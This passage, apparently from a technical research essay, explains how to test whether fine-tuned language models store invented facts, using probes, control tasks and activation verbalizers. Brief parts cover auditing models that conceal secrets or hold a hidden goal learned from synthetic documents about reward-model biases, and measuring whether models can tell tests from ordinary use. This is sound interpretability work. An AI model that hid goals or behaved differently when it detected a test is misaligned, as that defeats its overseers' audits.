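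The researcher can recognise the plateau from the model's loss on the drinks. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. With $p_i$ again standing for the share of people who like drink $i$, a model that knows these shares but nothing about individuals can at best reach an average loss of

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

For ten equally common drinks that all start with different tokens, this is $\ln 10$, or about 2.30. Zucchet and colleagues call it the no-knowledge baseline. If the loss falls below it on new sentences about those people, the model must have learned something about individuals. The overall loss is much less useful, because most of it comes from ordinary words. *What the Loss Curve Misses* found that pretraining with 4-bit numbers to save computation slows the learning of rare facts, and that this is not visible in the overall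 loss curve.

During the plateau, the models were learning the attention patterns they needed to recall facts. Zucchet and colleagues draw on earlier work for an account in which attention gathers the name at its last token, the MLPs add facts about the person there, and a later attention step picks out the fact that is needed. To test whether learning these attention patterns causes the delay, they trained a new model using the attention patterns of one that had already passed the plateau, and the plateau disappeared. This account is also the main reason to expect information about the drink in the activation at the name's last token. But these were small models trained only on biographies, and a large model fine-tuned on a few hundred new people may store facts about them differently.

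Zucchet and colleagues also took a model trained on biographies of one group of people and fine-tuned it on a new group. In the first few hundred steps, the model lost much of what it had learned about the old group while learning very little about the new one. The attention patterns stayed stable, so the researchers attribute the damage mainly to the MLPs, where new facts seem to corrupt old ones. Including some of the old biographies in the fine-tuning data helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial drop. They found that a model can also give confident but wrong answers about people who were not in its training data, so a confident answer about Gravos is not enough to show that the model has learned about him.

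Stopping too early can therefore leave a model that has forgotten old facts without properly learning the new ones. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi taught Llama-3.1-8B the codes of 800 medical terms (ataxia, for example, is HP:0001251), using five differently worded prompts for each. The model knew 2.8% of the codes at the start and had learned 71.9% after 20 epochs. It took an average of 2.9 epochs to learn a code of which it had latent knowledge and 11.4 epochs to learn one of which it had none. Invented associations should all belong to the slower group. The model saw each fact only five times per epoch, compared with 500 times in the PersonaQA recipes.

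In the same study, the researchers trained the model on 400 pairs from another list of terms, covering genes and cells, and tested it on pairs they had withheld. Of 379 withheld pairs that the model got wrong at first, it later got only 22 right, and it already had latent knowledge of most of those. Reassuringly, learning some arbitrary pairs evidently does little to help a model guess others. As in Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, the fine-tuning also damaged what the model already knew. Of 43 pairs it had known at the start, it got 24 wrong at some later point.

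*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) studies a similar situation on a larger scale, using 100,000 invented people for the initial training and another 20,000 for later training. In its dataset, different attributes do not share values, because the overlap could create conflicts between facts. The same precaution is easy to take in the drinks test, where no invented word should name both a drink and, say, a food.

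### Traces of the training topic

Fine-tuning on thousands of similar texts also has a side effect that could be mistaken for success. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models that had been fine-tuned on narrow topics, such as false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated texts, mostly looking at the first five tokens, and calculated the average difference between the activations at each position $j$:

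$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{fine-tuned}}_{j,n} - h^{\text{original}}_{j,n}\right)$$

The difference reflected the topic. For the cake model, the words most closely associated with the difference included "culinary". When the researchers amplified the difference in a model trained on risky financial advice and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about high-growth stocks.

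They then gave these results to a language model and asked it to work out what each model had been trained on. When it could also ask the models up to five questions, it identified at least the broad topic for 91% of them, but most of the specific details for only 30%. Without the activation results, the figures were 39% and 1%, even with 50 questions.

This seems to happen because all the training texts have something in common. A slight, constant shift toward cake helps a model predict texts about cake. When Minder and colleagues removed the shift, the models got worse at predicting their fine-tuning texts. Two of the three models tested also got better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the shift was a form of overfitting.

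The same thing could easily happen with invented biographies. After training on 36,000 texts about people who play Zephyrball and drink High Mountain Martinis, a model's activations may contain traces of these texts even when the input is "My name is Anna Smith". A verbalizer that picks up these traces might name one of the ten drinks for everybody. It would be right 10% of the time without having read any association, and that could look impressive compared with the untaught model's 0%.

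#### Mixing in ordinary text

Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated text to the training as possible without preventing the model from learning the intended material. They found that adding even 4,000 ordinary texts to 40,000 fine-tuning texts weakened the traces considerably. With 40,000 ordinary texts, the language model could no longer reliably identify the topics. However, the models also absorbed the false facts less well, most noticeably Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest Llama model they tried. The researcher should therefore repeat the recall check after changing the mixture.

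Karvonen and colleagues followed this advice for some of their other target models, using general chat for half or even 90% of the training data. Neither PersonaQA recipe mentions any ordinary text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used 95% ordinary web text for a different reason. When invented documents made up half or all of the training data, the models seemed only to memorise them word for word. At 5%, the models also got better, for a period, at predicting documents they had not seen. The same ratio would require adding 684,000 ordinary texts to the 36,000 PersonaQA texts, so this method can take a lot of compute.

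#### Comparing people within the dataset

Mixing reduces the traces but may not eliminate them, so the analysis should also account for them. The simplest way is to compare people from the same dataset. All 200 were in the same training run, and a shift that is the same for everyone can't be used to tell that Gravos likes brulvane and Thexyx doesn't.

The researcher can score the verbalizer's answers against the correct table and then against many random reshufflings of it. Suppose the verbalizer names one of the ten drinks for 100 of the 200 people and none of them for the rest. Against the reshuffled tables, it will be right about 10 people on average, or 5% of the 200. If it is right about 30 people in the correct table, the extra 20 cannot come from a general impression of the dataset. A verbalizer that says "brulvane" for everyone gets exactly 20 people right in every table, so it scores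 no better on the correct table than on the reshuffled ones.

She can ask yes/no questions about whether a person likes brulvane, covering the 20 people who do and 20 who don't. A verbalizer that has detected only the topic may well answer yes for all 40, because brulvane is a familiar part of that world. So she needs to measure how much more often it answers yes for the people who like brulvane than for those who don't.

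## Reading the association with a trained classifier

Now that the target model names people's favourite drinks when asked, the researcher wants to know whether the drink is present in the activation the model computes at a person's name, in a sentence that does not mention drinks. The simplest test is to train a probe. Its correct answers can come only from the activations, its own training labels or luck.

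### The procedure

For one attribute, the test goes as follows:

1. Give the target model the sentence "My name is Gravos Brixuna" and save the activation at one layer for the last token of the name. Do the same for all 200 people.
2. Set aside 40 people, 4 for each drink.
3. Train a probe to predict the drinks of the other 160 from their activations.
4. Have the probe predict the drinks of the 40 held-out people, and count how many it gets right.

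The usual probe is a multinomial logistic regression. It has a weight vector $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$ for each drink $k$, and it converts an activation $h$ into probabilities:

$$P(k \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot h + b_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{10} \exp(w_j \cdot h + b_j)}$$

Its answer is the drink with the highest probability. Training looks for the weights that minimise

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{160} \log P(a_i \mid h_i) + \lambda\left(\rho\,\lVert W\rVert_1 + \frac{1-\rho}{2}\,\lVert W\rVert_2^2\right)$$

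where $a_i$ is the drink of person $i$ and $W$ contains all the weights. The first part rewards the probe for giving a high probability to the right drink. The second part is regularisation, a penalty on large weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The penalty on absolute values pushes many weights to exactly zero, and the penalty on squares shrinks the rest. Li and colleagues gave the two equal weight, a combination called elastic net, and trained a separate probe for each attribute on activations from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B.

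### Regularisation, layer and token

This probe has 40,970 parameters and only 160 training examples. If the 160 activations are linearly independent, as 160 vectors of 4,096 numbers almost always are, then for any targets $t_1, \dots, t_{160}$ there is a weight vector $w$ with $w \cdot h_i = t_i$ for every person $i$. An unregularised probe can therefore classify all 160 training people correctly even if their drinks are random and the target model has no information about these people.

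Regularisation makes it harder for the probe to fit each person separately, so the probe relies more on patterns that many people share. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), a study of probes for the birth years of real people, gives another reason to regularise. It reports that unregularised probes tend to rely on features that do not change the model's output as expected when researchers alter them.

The right strength depends on the data, so the researcher should try several values on part of the 160 training people and keep the other 40 for the final test. Li and colleagues also ran their training algorithm for only 5 iterations, so it may have stopped before the weights settled. If so, a probe trained for longer could score higher.

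The choice of layer raises a similar problem. Li and colleagues used layer 15 to match one of their verbalizers, whereas *Pretty Linear Liars* used layer 8 of Llama-2-7B, after checking where an intervention had the most effect. A researcher who doesn't know which layer to use may want to try all 32, but she should not simply report the best result on the 40 test people. A single guessing probe rarely gets 8 or more right, but the best of 32 independent ones would do so about 75% of the time. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real figure is lower, but still too high. She should use the training people to choose the layer too.

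Which token the probe reads affects what the result means. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes a "fact probe", which reads the token of the person or thing in question, from an "answer probe", which reads the last token of the query. In "My name is Gravos Brixuna", the last token of the name is also the last token of the sentence, but the sentence isn't a query, so the probe is a fact probe. A probe that read the activation at "is" in "Gravos Brixuna's favourite drink is" would probably do very well, because the model is about to produce the drink. But the recall check has already shown that the model can do that.

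### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang asked whether a successful probe has found something in the activations or has just learned the task from its labels. They trained probes to predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, with a fixed random tag for each distinct word. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe could only get them right by recognising the word and memorising its tag. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

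$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are equally good at parts of speech, but the large one is nearly as good at random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised a great deal. Shrinking a probe's hidden layer made it much more selective and barely reduced its accuracy. A stronger weight penalty could also help, but dropout, then the most popular way to regularise probes, did not reliably do so.

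Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe that relies on knowing the word. In a test with invented names, a researcher who chose a layer by accuracy alone might pick the one where the names are easiest to recognise.

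*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects to selectivity as a goal because it penalises probes for memorising words, which is an important part of knowing a language. The paper recommends always using the most accurate probe. That may be good advice for parts of speech, but it does not help with the invented people, because the most accurate probe on the training names would be one that memorised the table.

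### Why only held-out names count

The table of invented people and their drinks has the same form as a control task because it gives each name one fixed random label. It is a control task until the researcher teaches the target model these associations.

Control tasks work only because the model being probed cannot have learned the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) states this assumption explicitly, after its own probe scored a surprising 74% on random part-of-speech tags. Teaching the target model a table of invented names and attributes deliberately breaks the assumption, so a high score can mean that either the target model or the probe learned the table.

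Scores on the training names cannot separate these explanations. Suppose the researcher draws another random table and does not teach it to the model. A weakly regularised probe could score nearly 100% on the training names with either table, so its selectivity would be about zero even if the model had learned the taught table perfectly. It is also not hard for a linear probe to recognise names. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) trained linear classifiers to tell from activations which entity a text was referring to, and they reached F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of around 0.9.

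*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) shows how often probes can memorise their training data. Of its 1,272 probes, which were small neural networks, 591 fitted their training data well, ranking the right answer in their top ten at least 95% of the time. On test data, only 165 of these ranked the right answer in their top ten at least half the time, and the other 426 did so less than 10% of the time.

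Testing a probe only on held-out names prevents memorised labels from raising its score. Hewitt and Liang point out that the best possible score on a control task is the share of test words that also appeared in training, plus whatever guessing adds on the rest. Most test words in their experiments had appeared in training, so memorising helped. When all the test names are new, a probe for an untaught table should score 10% by guessing, and the selectivity of a probe for the taught table is its score minus 10 percentage points.

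#### What the probe needs to find

To get a new person right, the probe has to use something that this person's activation shares with those of other people who like the same drink. A simple way to picture this is

$$h_i = n_i + v_{a_i} + \varepsilon_i$$

where $n_i$ depends on the name, $v_{a_i}$ is the same vector for everyone who likes drink $a_i$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else. From 16 brulvane drinkers the probe can learn roughly what $v_{\text{brulvane}}$ looks like, and it can then recognise it in the activations of the other four. If the model instead encoded brulvane differently for each person, the probe would fail on new names, even though the model could still use the information itself.

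Theoretical work gives some reason to expect shared vectors. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on random tables in which each subject had one attribute for each of several relations. The vector that a model learned for a subject was approximately a sum of vectors for its attributes, and a small MLP selected the attribute for the relation being queried. When the researchers froze this MLP and gave the subjects suitable new vectors, the MLP also worked for a completely new table, so it had not memorised the original table.

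In an older account, the subjects' vectors are more or less random and the MLPs or attention layers store the pairings. The vectors for two brulvane drinkers would then have nothing in common until the model looked up their drinks, so a probe on an earlier layer would fail. Ravfogel and colleagues expect that in real models the shared structure may appear only in intermediate layers, especially for names that span several tokens.

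Testing on held-out names also avoids a puzzle about what it means for an activation to contain information. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* proves that activations cannot contain more information about a label than the text they came from, since the text determines them. The researcher's table assigns each name a drink, so the name determines the drink. An untaught model's activations also identify the name, so in this sense they contain as much information about the drink as the taught model's. But nobody could work out the drink from them without the table. With the taught model, a classifier trained on 160 people can work for 40 others.

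### The PersonaQA probe

Li and colleagues tested their probes on the 40 held-out people in the extended PersonaQA-Fantasy, with 10 labels per attribute. They report the accuracies to two decimal places, and each of the six corresponds to a whole number of people out of 40. The last column gives the probability that guessing, with a 10% chance of being right each time, would do at least as well.

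| Attribute | Accuracy | Right out of 40 | Probability by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.38 | 15 | under 0.0001 |
| Drink | 0.30 | 12 | 0.0004 |
| Sport | 0.25 | 10 | 0.005 |
| Music genre | 0.20 | 8 | 0.04 |
| Board game | 0.20 | 8 | 0.04 |
| Country | 0.18 | 7 | 0.10 |

These probabilities come from the binomial distribution. For $x$ right answers,

$$P(X \ge x) = \sum_{j=x}^{40} \binom{40}{j}\, 0.1^{\,j}\; 0.9^{\,40-j}$$

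At the usual 5% level, a probe needs 8 right answers, and every attribute except country passes. But if six independent probes all performed at chance, at least one would get 8 or more right about 23% of the time. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives 0.83% and raises the requirement to 10 right answers. Food, drink and sport still pass, but music genre and board game do not. Country fails at both thresholds, but its result is the least informative because the target model itself recalled few of the countries.

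So for at least three attributes, the probe seems to have found something that people with the same attribute have in common, but it probably misses most of what the model learned. The model recalled 91% of the foods (counting correct tokens), while the probe identified 15 out of 40, about what one would expect if it could read the food of 31% of people and guessed the rest. That estimate is rough because there were so few people. The 95% confidence interval for the food probe's accuracy is about 24% to 53%, which is too wide to conclude that foods are easier to read than drinks or sports.

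#### If the labels were unbalanced

All of this assumes that guessing is right 10% of the time. Li and colleagues give the number of labels as 10 in one place and as at most 10 in another, and they do not report how many people had each label. If a fifth of the people shared the same favourite food, a probe could get 20% right by always predicting that food. It would then need 13 right answers to be significant at the 5% level, and 15 after the correction. If the chance level were 20% for every attribute, either because one label was that common or because there were only five equally common labels, food would only just pass and the others would fail. The evidence for food is therefore fairly robust, but the evidence for drink and sport depends on the labels being reasonably balanced.

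#### Testing more people

A test on 40 people can also miss real effects. A probe with a true accuracy of 20%, twice the chance level, would classify 10 or more of them correctly only about 27% of the time. Cross-validation would detect such an effect much more often with the same 200 people. The researcher divides them into five groups of 40 and trains five probes, each on four of the groups, then tests each probe on the remaining group. This gives one test result for each of the 200 people. If we treat these results as independent, which is only approximately true, probes with 20% accuracy would pass the corrected threshold more than 90% of the time.

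### Running the same probe on other activations

Beating 10% on held-out names shows that the probe did not just memorise the table, but the names could still contain a clue to their attributes. Li and colleagues compare their probe only with verbalizers. Several other comparisons would make the result more convincing, and training a logistic probe for each would take little time.

#### Permuted labels

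The researcher can shuffle the drinks among the 160 training people, retrain the probe, test it on the 40, and repeat this many times. These scores show how well a probe does when there is nothing to learn. This method doesn't rely on the binomial formula or on balanced labels. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used 200 shuffles to test a probe that predicted how a 70-billion-parameter model would respond to a prompt. From layer 16 onward, the real probe beat all 200, which gives a probability of about 1/201, or 0.005. That would be just enough for a test of six attributes.

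However, shuffling also removes any accidental link between drinks and the spelling of names, which only the real probe could use.

A restricted shuffle controls for clues that the researcher can identify. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used one to test a probe that predicted which activations from a model's written reasoning would work when researchers transplanted them. Activations from early positions worked more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. The study therefore shuffled labels only among activations from the same position, and all 50 of the main probes still beat this control. The researcher could likewise shuffle drinks only among people whose surnames end with the same token.

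#### The untaught model

A researcher can check for clues she has not thought of by keeping the same names, drinks and split, and training the probe on activations recorded from the target model before it learned the biographies. This probe should score about 10%. If it scores 20%, the names predict the drinks to some extent, and only the part of the taught model's score above 20% counts as evidence of reading.

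A randomly initialised model is another common baseline. It hasn't been trained on language, but its activations still depend on the tokens. When Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's trained upper layers with untrained ones, a linear probe still predicted 96.3% of parts of speech correctly, almost the same as with the real ELMo. For invented names, the untaught model is the more demanding control, because its activations might also reflect what a name sounds like. The random model can help explain a failure, because if probes on both models beat 10%, the spelling of the names probably hints at the attribute.

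The second copy of the target model, trained on the same biographies with the drinks reassigned, is an even better comparison. A probe for the original drinks should still score 10% on this copy's activations.

#### Groups

The probe might also read a different attribute and infer the drink from that. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) checks for this in probes that predict where places are or when historical figures lived. It compares each probe with an "oracle" that is given only the country or century and predicts the average for that group. The researcher could build a similar oracle that predicts each held-out person's drink from their country, by choosing the most common drink among training people from there. If the researcher assigned countries and drinks independently, the oracle should get about 10% right. If it does much better, the drink probe may be reading the country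 instead of the drink.

### What another model could tell

The probe in *From Behavior to Mechanism* had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on each class) of 0.866. A second probe, trained on the activations of a model with only 1 billion parameters that had never produced the responses in question, reached 0.72. Much of the information the first probe used was therefore available in the activations of any model given the prompts.

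In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) made this comparison systematically. They wanted to know whether a model's activations reveal anything special about whether its answer to a question will be right. They treat an activation as having two parts:

$$h \approx z_{\text{public}} \oplus z_{\text{private}}$$

The public part is information about the question, such as its topic and how obscure it is, that any model could get by reading it. The private part is specific to the model, such as whether it retrieved the fact. To predict whether Llama-3.1-8B would answer correctly, they trained one probe on Llama's own activations and others on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and an embedding model, all reading the same questions. If the probe trained on Llama's activations predicts better than all the others, the difference, which they call the premium gap, is evidence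 of private information.

At first, only one of the three main models had activations that predicted its own success on factual questions better than the best outside model's activations did, and none did on mathematics.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that this was because the models tended to get the same questions right. The models agreed on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe that had learned when Gemma would succeed was usually right about Llama too. The researchers then scored the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They did not retrain the probes on those questions, because a probe could then have learned to predict the opposite of the outside model's result.

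On these questions, probes trained on each model's own activations did better than the best outside probe for all three factual datasets, but not for mathematics. The advantage was small, about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe's score and a perfect score. It was close to zero in early layers and became reliable at around layers 10 to 15, which fits the idea that it comes from retrieving facts. If invented facts behave similarly, layer 15 was a reasonable place for Li and colleagues to look, though perhaps a little early.

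The models have learned many of the same facts, which makes real questions difficult to use. Invented names remove most of this overlap. An outside model has never learned that Gravos likes brulvane, so a probe on its activations should score 10%, and anything above that must come from the names. The second copy, with reassigned drinks, provides a stronger test because it has learned a different drink from the target model for nine people in ten. The researcher can therefore create disagreements between models, which Ashuach and colleagues had to search for.

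### Whether the probe works in other sentences

So far, every activation has come from the sentence "My name is X". A probe might read the drink there and fail in other sentences.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) shows how much wording can affect a method for measuring whether models can tell a test from ordinary use. The method subtracts the average activation on prompts that look like ordinary use from the average on prompts that announce a test, then checks how well the resulting direction separates new examples. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and combined them into 36 pairs, using the same tasks throughout.

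When he built the direction twice from one pair of wordings, using different tasks, the two versions were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions built from different pairs had a similarity of only 0.37. Whether larger models seemed more or less aware of being tested also depended on the wording. In the main experiment, differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in scores.

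More tasks would hardly have made the scores more reliable. Noël calculates a reliability coefficient, which would be 1 if the scores ranked the models perfectly consistently. With one pair of wordings it was 0.018. Unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541.

The problem is probably less severe for invented names. In Noël's experiments, the wording defined what the direction was supposed to measure, and his directions are differences between averages rather than trained classifiers. In the drinks test, the labels come from the table and the same words surround every name, so the wording cannot by itself separate brulvane drinkers from anyone else. But it may affect whether the model retrieves the drink, and in what form. For example, the model might retrieve much less after "The parcel was addressed to Gravos Brixuna" than after "My name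 is", which introduces a person as many of the interviews in the training data do.

The researcher can test this by writing ten sentences that mention no drinks and end with the person's name. She trains the probe on 160 people in five of the sentences and tests it on the other 40 people in the remaining five. If the probe works for new people only in the sentences it was trained on, the target model may encode the drink differently in the other sentences or may not retrieve it in them.

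She has to split the data by person, putting all of a person's sentences in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the probe could memorise from a training sentence that Gravos likes brulvane, then recognise his name in a test sentence.

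## Reading the association with a language model

A probe has to be trained on the favourite drinks of 160 people before it can predict anyone else's. An auditor trying to find out what a model has learned usually has no such list, and may not know the possible answers. A verbalizer doesn't need the list. The researcher gives it activations from "My name is Gravos Brixuna", asks for the person's favourite drink, and checks the answer against her table.

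The disadvantage is that a whole language model now comes between the activation and the answer. How that model uses the activation depends on its training, and none of the usual training methods directly rewards reporting a fact that another model learned from biographies.

### Patchscopes and SelfIE

The cheapest verbalizer is a copy of the model with no extra training at all. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, describe the general method. For the drinks test, it would go like this:

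1. Run the target model on "My name is Gravos Brixuna" and save the activation at the last token of the name.
2. Give a copy of the model a different prompt, such as "The favourite drink of x".
3. When the copy processes "x", replace its activation at some layer with the saved one.
4. Let the copy finish its computation and complete the sentence.

In symbols, step 3 is

$$\bar{h}^{\,\ell^*}_{i^*} \leftarrow f\left(h^{\ell}_{i}\right)$$

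where $h^{\ell}_{i}$ is the saved activation from layer $\ell$ and token $i$, and $\bar{h}^{\,\ell^*}_{i^*}$ is the one it replaces in the copy. The function $f$ can leave the activation unchanged if both models are the same. Otherwise, it has to translate between them.

The prompt can ask for anything. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a request for a description to follow how a model processes the last token of "Alexander the Great". When given activations from early layers, the copy described Great Britain, then the Great Depression. It described Alexander only when given activations from later layers. A model probably also needs a few layers to process an invented name of several tokens.

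The method guarantees that nothing else from the original sentence reaches the copy. But as Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out, the copy's remaining layers can add information, so a right answer does not prove that the activation contained all of it. In the drinks test, a copy of the taught model might receive a vector that identifies only Gravos and retrieve his drink from its own weights. The researcher should therefore use a copy made before the model was taught the biographies.

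*SelfIE* (2024) also has a model explain its own activations in words. Li and colleagues treat it as the same kind of method because it too places the last token's activation in a prompt that asks for an interpretation.

Untrained copies are very sensitive to the form of the prompt. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) averaged a model's activations over a scientific document and inserted the result into another prompt. The model replied that the document was empty when the prompt asked for its topic. When the prompt instead began "The following is a scientific abstract", the continuation contained some information about the topic, though 100 of 500 outputs became repetitive.

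### LatentQA and Activation Oracles

An untrained copy has never met a middle-layer activation in place of a word. LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, deals with this by training the copy on examples that each consist of activations, a question and an answer. As Barez and colleagues describe it, another language model writes both the question-answer pair and a "control prompt" that gives the target model some property to represent. The control prompt might tell a chatbot to work quantum mechanics into its next reply. The verbalizer then receives activations from the conversation and a question about how the chatbot engages the user, and it should mention quantum mechanics. Training minimises

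$$-\sum_{t} \log P\left(a_t \mid h, q, a_{<t}\right)$$

where $h$ stands for the activations, $q$ for the question and $a_t$ for the $t$-th token of the answer.

This loss rewards anything that makes the right answer more likely. If the activations come from the control prompt, the verbalizer can recover the prompt's words and work out the answer from them. In some examples the activations come only from the conversation that follows, so the verbalizer has to find what attention carried forward from the prompt. That is closer to the drinks test, but the information still comes from text the target model has just read, not from its weights.

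Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, suspect that many of the LatentQA answers can't be recovered from the activations, in which case training on them teaches the verbalizer to guess. They had a language model split a target model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second part. Each question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the target model's activations on that text. Using these questions instead of LatentQA raised the verbalizer's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance.

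Karvonen and colleagues call their verbalizers Activation Oracles. They trained them on three kinds of task:

- 64,000 LatentQA examples
- 336,000 yes/no questions about texts, such as whether a film review is positive
- 600,000 examples in which the verbalizer predicts the tokens just before or after the ones whose activations it receives.

The prompt contains a question mark as a placeholder for each activation. After the verbalizer's second layer, its own activation $h_i$ at placeholder $i$ becomes

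$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \cdot \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

where $v_i$ is the activation from the target model. The formula rescales $v_i$ to the length of $h_i$ and adds it. Activations from different layers, which can differ greatly in length, therefore all arrive at the same strength. LatentQA replaces the placeholder's activation instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacement at the second layer, the activations at the placeholders grew 100,000-fold during training.

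The prediction task needs no labels, so it can use any text. Predicting earlier tokens trains a verbalizer in text inversion. Predicting later tokens could also teach it to read what the target model expects, although in web text the preceding words are often enough to guess them well. Bauer and colleagues used text that the target model had written, which improved their benchmark score only slightly, from 0.244 to 0.274.

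Karvonen and colleagues trained their verbalizers only on activations from the original model, before any fine-tuning. A verbalizer that names Gravos's drink would therefore be doing something it was not trained to do. The researchers also warn that their verbalizers often answer when they have little evidence, because their training did not teach them to express uncertainty.

Verbalizers that Bauer and colleagues trained on narrow tasks could match linear probes but never clearly beat them. If the researcher only wants to know whether ten known drinks can be told apart, a probe is simpler. A verbalizer is worth the added complexity if it works for people and attributes that nobody labelled.

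### Natural Language Autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a verbalizer without questions or answers. The verbalizer writes a description of an activation, and a second model, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training minimises the error

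$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

where $AV$ is the verbalizer, $z$ its description and $AR$ the reconstructor. Both start as copies of the target model, and the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation.

At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, so the researchers start by training both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads a text and describes what a language model would probably be representing at the end of it. The verbalizer learns to produce this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. The researchers then use reinforcement learning, in which the verbalizer writes several descriptions of an activation and learns to favour those from which the reconstructor can most closely reproduce it. A penalty discourages the verbalizer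 from drifting too far from its earlier writing. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions.

The researchers measure progress by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average activation and 1 if its reconstructions are perfect. The fraction was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning.

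This training rewards a description for including whatever most helps rebuild the activation, which may not be the drink. If the drink accounts for 1% of the variance, naming it could raise the fraction explained by at most about 0.01, while the finished autoencoders leave 0.2 to 0.4 unexplained. A description of Gravos's activation might mention an introduction, an unusual name and an interview, but not drinks. But an unprompted mention of brulvane would be better evidence than an answer to a question about drinks, because the question gives the verbalizer something to guess from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make the same argument for reading activations without a question.

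They also report a case in which a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 had learned about a fictitious University of Oxford study from synthetic documents. The study listed the biases of the models that score chatbots' answers in training. The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes named the study, even on general prompts such as "What is your hidden goal?", although its training text did not include the documents. But the researchers had started the autoencoder from the model trained on the documents, so the verbalizer had learned about the study too.

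### What to read and how to ask

#### One activation or many

Karvonen and colleagues got better results from the activations of a whole prompt than from a single activation in every comparison except the secret-word test, where reading from the start of the model's reply worked best. In one of Bauer and colleagues' tests, the verbalizer had to explain why a model was about to revise its reasoning. It scored 1.26 out of 5 with the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. It also invented fewer details when given more activations.

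More activations also make text inversion easier, but this matters less when the text does not mention drinks, so the researcher can give the verbalizer all of the activations. To compare the verbalizer with her probe, though, she should give both the same single activation.

#### The layer

For simple classification, Karvonen and colleagues' verbalizers did about equally well with activations from a quarter to three-quarters of the way through the target model, and much worse with those from the first tenth. For secrets that the target model had learned to conceal, activations from halfway through worked better than those from three-quarters of the way through. Bauer and colleagues got their best single-layer results at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, 62% of the way through. Using layer 22 instead of layer 18 raised the benchmark score by 0.025, and providing layers 21 to 25 together raised it by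 0.05.

Recovering the input text may require a different layer from reading the association. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* found that the best methods for recovering input text used layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B, at the end of the model. In the Oxford case, an autoencoder trained just before the model's midpoint mentioned the scoring models' biases as a known phenomenon, but one trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned only individual biases. If the researcher chose a layer by how well the verbalizer recovers names, she might miss the drinks associated with them.

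#### The strength of the injection

Bauer and colleagues found that doubling the added vector in Karvonen and colleagues' formula helped a little overall. The improvement was larger for avoiding invented details, where the score rose from 79% to 85%. They suggest that language models normally spread their attention over many tokens, so a single important one has to stand out.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale the activation to a fixed length and insert it as if it were a word. As a rule of thumb, they recommend the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the chosen layer, which is much longer than a normal word vector. To find a good length, they trained the verbalizer once with the correct summaries and once with randomly assigned ones, and looked for the length that gave the largest difference in final loss. This procedure would work for any verbalizer trained on labelled examples.

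#### The wording of the question

For each question about real facts, Li and colleagues tested four rewordings with the same meaning, using activations from layer 15. The average score fell by 0.044 for the LatentQA verbalizer and by 0.014 for Patchscopes, which had a lower score to begin with. Some individual changes lowered scores much more. Shortening "The birthplace of origin for" to "The birthplace of" reduced the score on one task by as much as 60%. In another example, given activations from a phrase about a New Zealand fifty-cent coin, the LatentQA verbalizer named the fifty-cent coin when asked for the "official currency" but correctly named the New Zealand dollar when asked for the "monetary unit".

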